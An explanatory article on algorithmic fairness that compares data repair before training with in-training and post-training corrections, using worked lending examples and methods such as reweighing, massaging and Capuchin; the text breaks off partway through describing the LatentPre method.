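# Repairing Data First: Pre-processing Compared with In-processing and Post-processing for Fair Machine Learning

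## Three places to correct an unfair model

Fair machine learning, also known as algorithmic fairness, studies how predictive models come to treat groups of people unequally and how to measure and reduce that inequality. Banks, employers and courts use such models to estimate whether a person will repay a loan, suit a job or commit another crime. The models learn from records of past cases. If those records reflect prejudice against a group or include few cases from it, the predictions can disadvantage that group without anyone intending it. The characteristic that defines the groups, such as sex or race, is called the protected attribute (S).

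Researchers group remedies for an unfair model by when they act. Pre-processing changes the training data so that models trained on it are fairer. In-processing changes the training algorithm by adding a constraint or a penalty. Post-processing changes a trained model's scores, thresholds or decisions without changing the model itself. Hort and colleagues reviewed 341 studies and counted 123 publications on pre-processing, 212 on in-processing and 56 on post-processing, with some in more than one category (cited in Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026, *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*). The particular hope for pre-processing is that data repaired once might serve any later model, task or user.

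### From past records to decisions

All of these methods intervene in supervised learning, in which a computer program derives a rule for prediction from examples with known outcomes. Suppose a bank wants to predict who will repay a loan. It first collects data on past borrowers, recording for each borrower *i* a list of features xᵢ, such as income and occupation, and a label yᵢ, which is 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 otherwise. It then trains a model, using a learning algorithm to look for a function r(x) whose values are close to the labels, for instance by minimizing the sum of the squared differences (r(xᵢ) − yᵢ)². The bank uses this function to give each new applicant a score, which ideally equals P(Y = 1 | X = x), the share of people with features x who repay. Finally, the bank makes a decision Ŷ, approving the loan (Ŷ = 1) if the score exceeds a threshold t.

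The best threshold depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. It is 1/2 if a bad loan and a missed good customer cost the same, as the textbook chapter *Classification* explains. In the chapter's lending example, a bad loan costs six times what a good one earns, so a bank gains only from applicants who score above 6/7, or about 0.86.

Suppose now that the bank's records cover 200 past applicants, 100 in group A and 100 in group B. In group A 60 repaid, and in group B 30 did. The share of a group whose true label is positive is its base rate, so the base rates are 60% and 30%, and the gap in the labels is

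P(Y = 1 | S = A) − P(Y = 1 | S = B) = 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30,

or 30 percentage points. The bank has not yet trained anything, and the gap is already there. A model that predicted every one of these labels correctly would approve 60 people in one group and 30 in the other.

Pre-processing takes place after data is collected and before the model is trained. *What about fairness, bias and discrimination?*, guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, describes a bank whose system gives women lower credit scores in testing. One possible cause is that few women applied for loans in the past, so most of the data is about men. The algorithm then fits the men's patterns and may underrate women, even if the women in the records repaid more often than the men. The bank can add records of loan applications from women and train on the larger dataset.

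In-processing happens during training. Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026), in *Where to Intervene?*, give the two usual forms. Let L(h; D) be the prediction error of a model h on data D. The algorithm can minimise L(h; D) only among models whose unfairness is below a tolerance τ, or it can minimise L(h; D) + λΩ(h), where Ω measures unfairness and λ sets its weight relative to prediction error. Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice*, used the second form at Google on a classifier that flags items breaching a product's policy. Among items that followed the policy, the classifier wrongly flagged those from one group of users 5.3 times as often as those from everyone else. The team added a penalty to the training objective for correlation between the model's scores and group membership.

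*Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes an example of post-processing in LinkedIn's search tool for recruiters. A model scores the candidates for a search, and a separate program reorders them without changing the scores. If the qualified pool holds 32,000 men and 48,000 women, the target shares are 40% and 60%, and the first ten places need at least four men and six women. In the simplest version, the program fills the list from the top. When a group is about to fall below its minimum, the program takes that group's highest-scoring candidate. Otherwise, it takes the highest-scoring candidate from any group still below its maximum.

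### Measuring unequal treatment

Correcting a model requires someone to decide what counts as correct. Suppose the bank tests a model on its 200 past applicants, whose outcomes it knows. The model would have approved 64 people in group A, of whom 48 repaid, and 32 in group B, of whom 24 repaid.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, out of all applicants | 64 of 100 (64%) | 32 of 100 (32%) |
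| Approved, out of those who repaid (true positive rate) | 48 of 60 (80%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Approved, out of those who did not repay (false positive rate) | 16 of 40 (40%) | 8 of 70 (11%) |
| Repaid, out of those approved (precision) | 48 of 64 (75%) | 24 of 32 (75%) |

The demographic parity gap compares the first row, the rates of positive decisions:

| P(Ŷ = 1 given S = A) − P(Ŷ = 1 given S = B) |

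Here the gap between the groups' positive prediction rates is 32 points, slightly more than the gap in the labels. Demographic parity holds when the gap is zero. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, objected that a lender could meet this standard by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approved the same percentage of each. They also objected that the standard rules out a perfect predictor when base rates differ between groups.

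They proposed to compare people with the same true outcome instead. Equal opportunity means equal true positive rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = B).

Those who would pay a loan back then have the same chance of getting one, whichever group they belong to. The bank's model meets this standard, at 80% in both groups. Equalized odds is stricter, since it also covers the people who would not repay:

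P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, S = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, S = B), for both y = 0 and y = 1.

On this the model fails, because 40% of the non-payers in group A would have received a loan and only 11% of those in group B. (In many applications the "positive" prediction is the unwelcome one, as with the flags at Google. A false positive is then a harm to the person and no longer a lucky break.)

Calibration concerns the score R that precedes the decision. A score is calibrated within groups if, for every value r,

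P(Y = 1 | R = r, S = A) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, S = B) = r.

Of the applicants with a score of 0.75, three quarters should repay in both group A and group B. The nearest equivalent for a yes-or-no decision is equal precision, which the bank's model has.

All these quantities are estimates, and they are less precise for small groups. Ferrara (2026) argues in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that auditors who compare a single figure with a fixed threshold often flag noise in small groups and miss real disparities in large ones. With 100 people per group, the standard error of the 30-point gap in the labels is about 7 points, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap. With ten people per group, the standard error would be about 21 points.

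Whether a model counts as fair can depend on the measure used. COMPAS is a commercial score that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the score's developer, replied that a high-risk rating was equally precise for both groups. Both findings hold in the same data from Broward County, Florida, where 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the first finding follows from the second when the groups reoffend at different rates.

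When base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, the definitions cannot in general all hold at once. For yes-or-no decisions, Chouldechova derives this from an identity that holds for every classifier: the false positive rate equals p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × the true positive rate, where p is the base rate. If precision and true positive rates are equal across groups, the false positive rates must differ in proportion to p/(1 − p), which is 1.5 in group A and 0.43 in group B. Group A's false positive rate must therefore be 3.5 times group B's, as it is in the table. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a matching theorem for scores. Scores can be calibrated within groups and also have equal averages across groups for people with the same true outcome only if prediction is perfect or base rates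 are equal. Demographic parity also conflicts with equalized odds. A group's approval rate is its false positive rate plus p times the difference between its true and false positive rates. If both rates are the same in the two groups, different base rates produce different approval rates unless the true and false positive rates are equal, in which case approval is unrelated to repayment. A bank must therefore choose a definition before it corrects its model, wherever in the process it intervenes.

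### Why deleting the protected attribute is not enough

A simpler approach than any of these, called fairness through unawareness, is to remove the column that records sex or race and let the model learn from the rest. It fails because the remaining features can contain ways of predicting the protected attribute, which Hardt and colleagues and others call redundant encodings. If everyone in group A lived north of a river and everyone in group B lived south of it, the bank's model could learn the two base rates from the address and score people exactly as if it had the group column.

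Features that stand in for a protected attribute are called proxies. The ICO warns that where more women than men work part-time, a model that uses working hours to recommend redundancies may discriminate by gender. Other features act as proxies only in combination. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) contrasts the name on a résumé, which can reveal gender by itself, with a person's browsing history, where many visits together can reveal it. Suppose a feature is normally distributed and its average differs between two equally large groups by a fifth of a standard deviation. With that feature alone, the best guess about a person's group is right 54% of the time. With a hundred such features, independent of one another, it is right 84% of the time. *Classification* notes that an algorithm will pick up such an encoding simply because it improves accuracy, so deleting the protected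 attribute may leave essentially the same classifier.

In *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026) tested how much information about gender remains in ordinary financial data after gender itself is removed. They removed it from 30,000 Taiwanese credit records and trained separate models to predict it from the remaining fields. The best model reached an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.65, which means that, given one random person of each gender, it would rank them in the right order 65% of the time, compared with 50% for pure guessing. Age and marital status helped most, but credit limits and bill amounts also helped. Models that predicted default on the same data did well on the usual fairness measures, with small gaps in both approvals and error rates. Navya and colleagues take these results as proof of hidden discrimination, but the experiment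 doesn't prove that. It shows that gender could be predicted modestly better than chance, but not whether the default models made any use of that information.

Finding the proxies is difficult. In *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, Sharma (2026), who works at the lender Upstart, notes that an average measure such as correlation can overlook a feature that reveals the group for only a few people. For example, a yes-or-no feature might be "no" for everybody outside a group and "yes" for some of its members. It reveals little about most people, but anyone with a "yes" must belong to the group. Sharma's test searches each feature for the value, or range of values, with the highest share of group members. It also adjusts the cut-off for the size of the group. A fixed rule that flags any range where 95% belong to the group would require evidence that multiplies the prior odds by 19 for a group that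 makes up half the population, and by 614 for one that makes up 3%. However, the test looks at one feature at a time, so it would not catch a browsing history.

The bank also cannot delete every proxy it finds. Length of credit history is a plausible proxy for age, but in Sharma's illustration it is also valuable for judging whether an applicant will repay.

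## The argument for repairing the data first

Since a bank cannot delete every proxy for sex or race, it might instead alter them so that they still help predict repayment but no longer reveal an applicant's group. This takes more work than dropping a column, but the bank might have to do it only once.

Suppose the altered records sort applicants into three categories, and groups A and B each have 20% of their members in category 1, 50% in category 2 and 30% in category 3. A loan officer who approves categories 2 and 3 approves 80% of each group. A marketing team that targets category 1 reaches 20% of each group. Any model that uses only these categories has a demographic parity gap of zero, because the categories have the same distribution in both groups.

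In *Learning Fair Representations* (2013), Zemel, Wu and colleagues turned this idea into a machine learning method. They built on a scheme they credit to Cynthia Dwork and others, in which an impartial party, perhaps a regulator, converts each person's record into a new representation, and several vendors then build their own classifiers. That scheme required someone to supply a measure of how similar any two people were, and it covered only the people already in the dataset. Zemel and colleagues learned both the conversion and a limited measure of similarity from data, so their method also worked for new people.

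### The premises

Other researchers have since added their own reasons to begin with the data. None of them sets out the whole argument, but together their claims come to this:

1. Most of the bias in a model comes from its data. For this reason Mahoney, Varshney and Hind (2020), in *AI Fairness*, a guide to IBM's free software for fair machine learning, call pre-processing "the optimal time to mitigate bias".
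2. A repair can remove group membership from the data and leave most of the other information in place. Zemel and colleagues call the result a "sanitized" representation.
3. Any learning algorithm will then produce a fair model. Zemel and colleagues write that their representation can "turn any classification algorithm into a fair classifier". Calmon, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Optimized Data Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention*, call pre-processing "the most flexible" approach, partly because it is "independent of the modeling algorithm".
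4. The repaired data also suit prediction tasks that nobody had in mind during the repair. Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, design their method for "third parties with unknown objectives".
5. The models are fair whoever trains them. Nielsen (2020), in *Practical Fairness*, reports that many people regard pre-processing as the most flexible intervention because, done well, it "can prevent downstream misuse or carelessness leading to discrimination".

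Conclusion: an organisation should repair its data once, as early as it can, instead of correcting each model.

The claim that bias starts in the data is a reason to look for it there, but it doesn't establish which stage is best for correcting it. A bank whose records show a 30-point gap in the labels can still adjust its decisions after the model has made its predictions. IBM's guidance is divided. *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018), written by the team that built the software of that name, bases the choice on what users are allowed to change: pre-processing if they may modify the training data, in-processing if they may change the learning algorithm, and post-processing if they can do neither. IBM's *Advertising Playbook for AI Fairness 360*, however, states that "the earlier in the pipeline you are, the more effective you can be", and describes in-processing as the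 least flexible option because it requires changing the algorithm. IBM gives no measurements to support this ranking, and adds on the same page that no single method is best on every dataset and every measure.

Mahoney and colleagues give a worked example in which repairing a set of census records reduces the gap in favourable labels between white and non-white people from 10.5 to 5.1 points. However, they measure only the repaired data and leave model training to a separate demonstration. They also warn that data can be biased in complex ways, which makes it hard to produce a new dataset that is both accurate and unbiased.

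### Three kinds of flexibility

When Calmon and colleagues call pre-processing "most flexible", they mean flexible across algorithms, while Nielsen uses the same words to mean flexible across people. The argument for repairing the data first also includes flexibility across prediction tasks. A repair can provide one of these three kinds of flexibility without the others.

Flexibility across learning algorithms, which lets the bank's analysts replace a simple formula with a neural network and still get a fair model of repayment, depends on premise 3. Calmon and colleagues aim for this flexibility. Their method alters the features together with one recorded outcome, such as past loan approvals, and limits how strongly the altered outcome depends on the protected attribute. Analysts can then train any algorithm to predict that outcome. The limit does not apply if a team pairs the same features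 with a different outcome.

Even this promise can go further than what has been proved. Zemel and colleagues represent each person as a list of probabilities, and their training procedure pushes the two groups towards the same average for each entry. They prove that if these averages match, any weighted sum of the probabilities gives both groups the same average score. That does not guarantee equal approval rates. Suppose that on one entry everyone in group A has 0.5, while half of group B has 0 and the other half has 1. Both groups average 0.5, but a bank that approves everyone above 0.7 on that entry approves nobody in group A and half of group B.

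Flexibility across prediction tasks depends on premise 4. With it, the bank's savings department could use the same records as the loan department to predict who will open an account. This makes the repair harder, because the data must keep information whose value nobody can yet judge. Zemel and colleagues tested this flexibility on only one additional task and called the result an initial investigation.

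Flexibility across data users depends on premise 5. If it holds, the bank could pass its records to a partner that doesn't care about fairness. In the conference talk *LAFTR*, Madras (2018) distinguishes the indifferent vendor, who only wants useful predictions, from the malicious vendor, who wants to discriminate as much as possible. An indifferent vendor will exploit leftover traces of group membership when they improve its predictions. A malicious one will exploit any trace, using whatever algorithm finds it best, so protection against malicious users has to cover every algorithm too. In *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, Chouldechova and Roth (2018) accept that other parties could "in principle" use repaired data without any risk of disparate outcomes, but add that a user with more powerful models than those that hid the group membership may be able to recover it.

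All three kinds need premise 2, since a repair is useless if it leaves group membership in the data or removes everything else. The argument promises no flexibility in two respects, one of which is the choice of protected attribute. Creager (2019) observes in *Flexibly Fair Representation Learning by Disentanglement* that existing fair representations adapt to new tasks but not to new protected attributes, so a dataset repaired for sex may need another repair for race.

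The party that repairs the data also chooses the fairness standard for everyone who uses them. Before a model is trained, there are no predictions and so no error rates to equalise. Calmon and colleagues set equal error rates aside as less relevant to pre-processing for this reason, and IBM notes that most pre-processing methods aim for equal outcomes across groups. This may be a problem for a later user who needs equalized odds, which conflicts with demographic parity when base rates differ.

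### Regulator, producer and user

Someone therefore needs the authority to choose. McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2017), in *Provably Fair Representations*, divide the work among three parties. A data regulator oversees fairness, a data producer repairs the data, and a data user trains models on it. In their lending example, the regulator is a government authority, the producer is a credit bureau, and the user is a bank.

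The credit bureau uses people's features and group membership to learn a function f that turns a record x into a repaired record f(x). It does not need to know who repaid, which helps because those labels may belong to the bank. The bank receives the repaired records, adds its own labels and trains a model. When a new customer applies, the bureau runs that customer's record through f and the bank bases its decision on the repaired record. The bureau reports to the regulator on fairness. It reports to the bank on how useful the repaired data are and on the "cost of mistrust", McNamara and colleagues' term for the performance lost compared with a single trusted party that has full access to the protected attribute.

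The roles are split because the bank makes money from accurate predictions and may neglect fairness to get them. McNamara and colleagues also leave the labels unchanged, because a bank that cares about actual repayment has little incentive to predict an altered version of it. They see a weakness in testing repaired data by training one model and checking whether it discriminates. A bank could pick a weak algorithm that fails to detect group membership, which would make the data look fairer than they are. They therefore want a guarantee that covers every model trained on the data.

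The bureau learns f once but must apply it to every new applicant for as long as the bank uses the model, so the repair is less of a one-off than the phrase "repair once" suggests. The bank must also do without the original records. If it keeps copies of application forms with the real addresses and incomes, it can train on those, and the bureau's guarantee no longer applies.

Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning*, place the same three roles inside one company. The leadership wants its engineering, sales and marketing teams to use customer data, but must make sure their decisions do not discriminate. If every team trains on the raw data with its own fairness method, the leadership has to audit every model, which Pouget and colleagues say can become prohibitively complex and expensive. The leadership can instead act as regulator,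 setting the standard and having one trusted team repair the data for the others. The repaired data must then reduce discrimination and still be useful enough for any task the teams take on.

### What one repair would save

Suppose the company has 12 teams and each trains three models. Correcting every model takes 36 corrections and 36 audits, against one repair and one audit if the argument holds in full. If each team's three models all predict the same thing, the saving breaks down by the kind of flexibility that the repair provides:

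| Approach | Corrections or repairs | Audits |
|---|---|---|
| Correct every model separately | 36 | 36 |
| Repair the data for each task; any algorithm will do | 12 | 12 |
| Repair once for all tasks, but still check every model | 1 | 37 |
| Repair once for all tasks, and trust any user with the result | 1 | 1 |

Using the same repaired data across algorithms is enough to remove two thirds of the work. Most of the remaining work disappears only if the repair also serves tasks that its producer did not plan for. Audits of individual models would be the last work removed, and a cautious company might never drop them. Dropping them would avoid more work over time, because teams that retrain their models every quarter would otherwise need 144 audits a year.

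The count leaves out what the teams lose by working with altered data. Let c be the cost of correcting and auditing one model, and R the cost of repairing and auditing the data. Let ℓ be the amount by which a model trained on repaired data is worth less to the company than one corrected individually. With n models, the single repair pays for itself if

n(c − ℓ) > R.

Suppose c = 10 and R = 120, in thousands of dollars. If each model loses 4 in value, the repair pays off beyond 20 models, so a company with 36 should do it. If each model loses 8, the company needs more than 60. Once ℓ reaches c, the repair doesn't pay off, however many models the company has. The case for a single repair therefore depends heavily on how much accuracy the models lose, even for a company with many models.

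### Data release and synthetic data

Auditing every model inside a company is expensive but possible. Once data leave the organisation, the producer may not know which models exist. Calmon and colleagues had this problem in mind in 2017 when they gave their other reason for calling pre-processing flexible, which was that organisations can build it into how they release and publish data.

Sohn, Lin and Song (2026), in *Task-tailored Pre-processing*, restate the argument for pre-processing in terms of a market where companies share data, sell data subscriptions and use generative models to produce synthetic records. A data manager could add a fairness step to such a model. The people who receive its output would then, in the paper's words, "unwittingly protect fairness" without using any fairness technique of their own.

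But Sohn and colleagues give up the promise that one repair will serve every task. They measure dependence with the Hirschfeld–Gebelein–Rényi correlation ρ, which is the highest correlation that anyone can obtain between some function of the features X and some function of the protected attribute S. It is zero only if the two are independent. A model u is itself a function of the features, so its predictions can never depend on the protected attribute more strongly than the features do:

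ρ(u(X), S) ≤ ρ(X, S).

A repair that brings the right-hand side down to zero makes every possible model satisfy demographic parity, including models that nobody will train. Sohn and colleagues argue that this can sacrifice more accuracy than necessary. Their method instead reduces the left-hand side for a model of one chosen task. They also derive conditions under which other people's models for that task become fairer and remain useful. In a small artificial example, three kinds of model balanced accuracy and fairness better when trained on data repaired this way than on data from two earlier, task-independent repairs. Because each repair is made for one task, the company with 12 teams would still need 12 repairs.

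### What must be true

Whether an organisation can rely on a single repair comes down to questions that proofs and experiments can answer:

- Can a strong model still predict group membership from the repaired data, even if the models that guided the repair could not?
- Do different learning algorithms all produce fair models from the same repaired data, or only the ones that the producer tested?
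- Is there a guarantee for tasks that the producer has never seen, and which fairness standards does it cover?
- When people use the data for such tasks, are the predictions accurate enough to be worth having?
- How much accuracy does a model lose in comparison with one that its own team corrected during or after training?
- Does the producer have lawful access to the protected attribute, and can it keep users away from the original records?
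- If a user starts from a model that someone else has already trained on other data, does repairing the user's data still make the final model fair?

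## Repairing the rows and labels of a training set

A bank can repair its records by changing how much each past loan counts in training or by changing the recorded outcomes, without altering anyone's income or address. *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) describes three such repairs: reweighing, sampling and massaging. Each gives the two groups the same share of positive labels in the training data.

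### Three ways to close the gap in the labels

Reweighing attaches a weight to every record. For a person in group s with label y, the weight is

W(s, y) = P(S = s) × P(Y = y) / P(S = s, Y = y).

The numerator is the share of records that would have this combination if repayment were unrelated to group membership, and the denominator is the actual share. Half of the bank's 200 past applicants belong to group A and 45% of all applicants repaid, so if the two were unrelated, A's repaid loans would make up 22.5% of the records. They actually make up 30%, which gives a weight of 0.225/0.30 = 0.75.

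| | Records | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, repaid | 60 | 0.75 | 45 |
| Group A, not repaid | 40 | 1.375 | 55 |
| Group B, repaid | 30 | 1.5 | 45 |
| Group B, not repaid | 70 | 0.786 | 55 |

Both groups now have a weighted repayment rate of 45%. During training, the algorithm multiplies the error on each record by that record's weight, so a mistake about a repaid loan counts twice as much in group B as in group A. AIF360, IBM's fairness toolkit, includes the method.

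Sampling builds a new training set with the counts in the last column. The simple version picks records at random, with repetition, within each of the four cells. Preferential sampling first trains a model to score every record, then duplicates and removes the records nearest the boundary between the two labels, on the theory that discrimination affects borderline cases most. The bank would drop the 15 lowest-scoring repaid loans in group A and duplicate the 15 lowest-scoring repaid loans in group B. Among the unpaid loans, it would duplicate the 15 highest-scoring in group A and drop the 15 highest-scoring in group B.

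Massaging changes the labels themselves. The number of labels to flip in each group is

M = gap × n(A) × n(B) / n = 0.30 × 100 × 100 / 200 = 15,

where n(A) and n(B) are the sizes of the groups and n is the total. The bank relabels as repaid the 15 unpaid loans in group B with the highest scores, and relabels as unpaid the 15 repaid loans in group A with the lowest. Each group then has 45 positive labels. No smaller number of flips would close the gap and keep the overall repayment rate the same, but 30 of the 200 labels are now untrue.

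Whether that matters depends on what the labels record. *Pre-processing Algorithms*, a university teaching text, describes relabelling as an attempt to mitigate historical bias. This makes sense for past hiring decisions, some of which may have been wrong. But a loan default is an event, and a bank that relabels it as a repayment is training its model on something that didn't happen. Kamiran and Calders also want to remove the gap in some cases where the labels are correct. Their example is a bank that cannot observe whether a borrower's family would help with the mortgage after a job loss, and finds that ethnicity predicts it. Using ethnicity would make the bank's model more accurate but would be illegal.

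### What happens when models train on the repaired data

Kamiran and Calders tested their repairs on several datasets. One was the Adult data, a set of 48,842 American census records in which the share of people earning over $50,000 is 19.45 percentage points higher among men than among women. They repaired only the training data and measured the results on unaltered records. With preferential sampling, the gap in a decision tree's predictions fell from 16.48 to 3.32 points, and the tree's accuracy fell from 86.05% to 84.3%. For a model that copies the majority label of the seven most similar people, the gap fell from 17.93 to 0.11 points.

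The same repair can therefore leave different gaps in different models. Kamiran and Calders found that it works best with "unstable" learners, which are sensitive to small changes in the training data. When they massaged the data and raised the number of similar people used for each prediction from 1 to 19, which makes the model more stable, both accuracy and the remaining gap increased. As they conclude, their methods can be combined with any classifier, but this does not guarantee a fair result.

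Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi (2025), in *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness*, confirmed that reweighing reduces the label gap to zero on the Adult, COMPAS and German credit data. The formula guarantees this, so the result is not evidence about the models. Their test of logistic regression on the Adult data is more informative. After reweighing, the difference in positive predictions stayed closer to zero across most decision thresholds at similar accuracy, although the gaps in error rates still fluctuated.

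Some of the gap survives because new applicants arrive unrepaired. Suppose the bank's model may use only one feature, income, which is either high or low:

| | High income, repaid | High income, not repaid | Low income, repaid | Low income, not repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 48 | 16 | 12 | 24 |
| Group B | 24 | 8 | 6 | 62 |

In the original records, 75% of high earners and 17% of low earners repaid. With the weights, these figures become 72% and 18%. A bank that approves everyone who is more likely than not to repay will approve only the high earners in both cases. They make up 64% of group A and 32% of group B, so the repair closes the gap in the labels without changing the gap in decisions.

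Reweighing does help against some proxies. If an address north of the river predicts repayment only because it reveals the group, it predicts nothing in the weighted data, so using it would not improve the model's predictions. But income also predicts repayment within each group, so a model will still use it, and new applicants from group B will still have lower incomes.

Some learning algorithms also have no obvious way to use weights. Sohn and colleagues give the example of nearest-neighbour models, which predict from the most similar past cases instead of minimising a total error. The bank could weight each neighbour's vote, but that would change the learner, which pre-processing was supposed to avoid. Kamiran and Calders propose sampling for such cases. It doesn't always help, since duplicating a record makes no difference to a model that uses only the nearest one.

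### The same weights on a second label

Suppose the bank's savings department now uses the weighted records to predict who will open an account. In the original data, 40% of each group opened one, so these labels need no repair.

| | Opened an account, among those who repaid | Opened an account, among those who did not | Rate before weighting | Rate after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10 of 60 | 30 of 40 | 40% | 48.75% |
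| Group B | 5 of 30 | 35 of 70 | 40% | 35% |

For group A, the weighted number of accounts is 10 × 0.75 + 30 × 1.375 = 48.75 out of 100. For group B, it is 5 × 1.5 + 35 × 0.786 = 35. The repair has created a gap of 13.75 points where there was none, because people who did not repay were more likely to open accounts, and the weights increase their influence in group A and reduce it in group B.

In general, if T = 1 means that a person opened an account, the weighted rate in group s is

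0.45 × P(T = 1 | repaid, s) + 0.55 × P(T = 1 | not repaid, s).

The two groups are certain to get equal rates if account-opening depends on group membership only through repayment, because both probabilities are then the same in each group. The repair would then carry over to the second task, but the bank cannot check whether this condition holds until it has the second label. Once it has that label, it could compute a weight for every combination of group, repayment and account. Each further yes-or-no label doubles the number of combinations, so ten labels and two groups would need 2,048 weights, far more than the number of records the bank has.

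Sampling has the same problem as reweighing, since it produces the same proportions. Massaging edits only the repayment column, so it would leave the account-opening rates at 40%. If a second label did have a gap, massaging would leave that unchanged too.

These repairs therefore carry over to other learning algorithms, with the reservations above, but not to other prediction tasks. Reweighing also gives little protection against careless data users, because it keeps all the original records, and anyone who ignores the column of weights is using unrepaired data.

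### Searching for better weights

The formula for the weights does not account for how a particular model will respond to them. In *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation*, Saini, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) used a genetic algorithm to search for better weights. Each candidate was a list of weights between 0 and 2, one for every combination of group and label. The algorithm used each candidate's weights to train a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, and measured the forest's predictive performance and unfairness. It then mixed and randomly altered the candidates with the best trade-offs to produce the next generation. Saini and colleagues compared the evolved weights with Kamiran and Calders's weights and with equal weights on 11 datasets, two of them medical, training 1,000 models per run for each method.

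The benefit depended heavily on the fairness objective. The evolved weights beat both alternatives on 10 of the 11 datasets when the search optimized accuracy and demographic parity, but on only two when it optimized accuracy and similar false negative rates across groups. With AUC in place of accuracy, they beat both on seven datasets for demographic parity and five for false negative rates.

Saini and colleagues suspect that demographic parity is easier to improve because a model can improve it by treating people worse. In their illustration, a model approves neither of the two people in group A and three of the four in group B. After reweighting, it still approves nobody in group A and approves only one person in group B. Nobody is better off, but the gap in approval rates falls from 75 to 25 percentage points and accuracy stays at four out of six.

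Across the 11 datasets, Kamiran and Calders's weights did not differ significantly from equal weights on either fairness objective. This is a poor result for a standard method, though the scoring may partly explain it. Saini and colleagues scored each method on the whole range of trade-offs its models covered, which favours a search that tries hundreds of different weights over a formula that supplies one set. They also tested only random forests.

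Evolved weights lose some of the flexibility that made reweighing attractive, because the search tailors them to one model. Sohn and colleagues point out that weights learned for one neural network are not guaranteed to work for other models. Some in-processing methods go further and recompute the weights repeatedly during training.

### Deciding which part of the gap to remove

All of these methods aim to remove the entire gap in the labels. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44.3% of the men who applied for graduate study and 34.6% of the women. But women had applied more often to departments with low admission rates, and a comparison within departments showed a slight advantage for women. Reweighing these records to close the overall gap would increase that advantage.

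Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Capuchin*, use the Berkeley case to argue for a more selective repair. Their system, also called Capuchin, asks its user to divide the features into two kinds. Admissible features are those through which the protected attribute may legitimately affect the outcome, such as the choice of department. All others are inadmissible, such as an applicant's hobbies. Capuchin then adds and deletes rows until, among people with the same admissible features, the label no longer depends on anything else:

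P(Y | protected, inadmissible, admissible) = P(Y | admissible).

Capuchin needs only the two lists, whereas earlier causal methods generally needed a full model of what causes what. People may still disagree about which list a feature belongs on.

If the bank declares income admissible, Capuchin can leave the high earners' rows unchanged, because 75% of them repaid in both groups. Among low earners, 12 of 36 repaid in group A and 6 of 68 in group B. One possible repair deletes ten repaid loans and three unpaid loans from group A and adds one unpaid loan to group B. These 14 row changes bring the repayment rate among low earners to 8.7% in both groups (2 of 23 and 6 of 69). In the repaired data, 57% of group A and 30% of group B repaid overall, a gap that remains by design because it comes from income.

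Finding the smallest repair is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large dataset. Capuchin can pass the problem to a MaxSAT solver, a program that satisfies strict logical rules while breaking as few optional ones as possible. Here the strict rules enforce the independence, and the optional ones keep each row unchanged. A simpler option, independent coupling, multiplies the separate frequencies within each admissible category. For the bank, this amounts to reweighing the high earners and the low earners separately.

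Salimi and colleagues prove that any "reasonable" classifier trained on the repaired data will be fair in their sense. The conditions are fairly demanding:

- The classifier must closely match the probabilities in the repaired data.
- It must use all the admissible features. A colleague who trained on address alone could reproduce most of the gap that the bank chose to keep.
- Among people with the same admissible features, new applicants must have the same mix of protected and inadmissible features as the repaired data.

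The guarantee also covers one label, so the savings department would need a repair of its own.

On the Adult data, Salimi and colleagues treated occupation, education, age and working hours as admissible and marital status as inadmissible. Marital status matters because the data record household income for married people, and more of the men are married. They measured discrimination by comparing the odds of a high-income prediction for men and women with the same admissible features. A partial repair with the MaxSAT solver removed almost half of the discrimination and reduced accuracy by only 1%.

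Capuchin's models were also much more accurate than models trained without the protected and inadmissible features. *Data Management for Causal Algorithmic Fairness* (2019), a summary of the work, explains that this was because the repair enforced independence only approximately. With exact independence, marital status would add nothing to a model that already had the admissible features, so the extra accuracy came largely from the dependence remaining after the repair.

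Salimi and colleagues also compared Capuchin with two repairs that aim for demographic parity, including that of Calmon and colleagues. On a simplified version of the COMPAS data, these two repairs brought the overall rates for black and white defendants closer together but made predictions less equal for people with the same number of past convictions and the same severity of charge. Some of these differences were small enough that they could be due to chance.

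### When the relevant attributes are missing

Capuchin's approach works best when the data contain enough admissible features. Zheng, Jiang and Tan (2026), in *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space*, consider a university that awards scholarships by predicting academic success. The university rules out test scores because wealthier students can pay for preparation and repeat attempts. But a high score from a poor student may be a sign of resilience, which helps at university and has no column of its own in the data. A repair that cuts the link between scores and success discards that information too.

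Their method, LatentPre, adds a hidden attribute to a statistical model of the data. The hidden attribute can affect the label and some of the inadmissible features, but it must be independent of the protected attribute. LatentPre proceeds in four steps:

1. It finds the inadmissible features that are directly linked to the label and splits them into two sets that depend on each other as little as possible. The two sets and the label then act as three separate clues to the hidden attribute, which is enough in nearly all cases to determine its effects.
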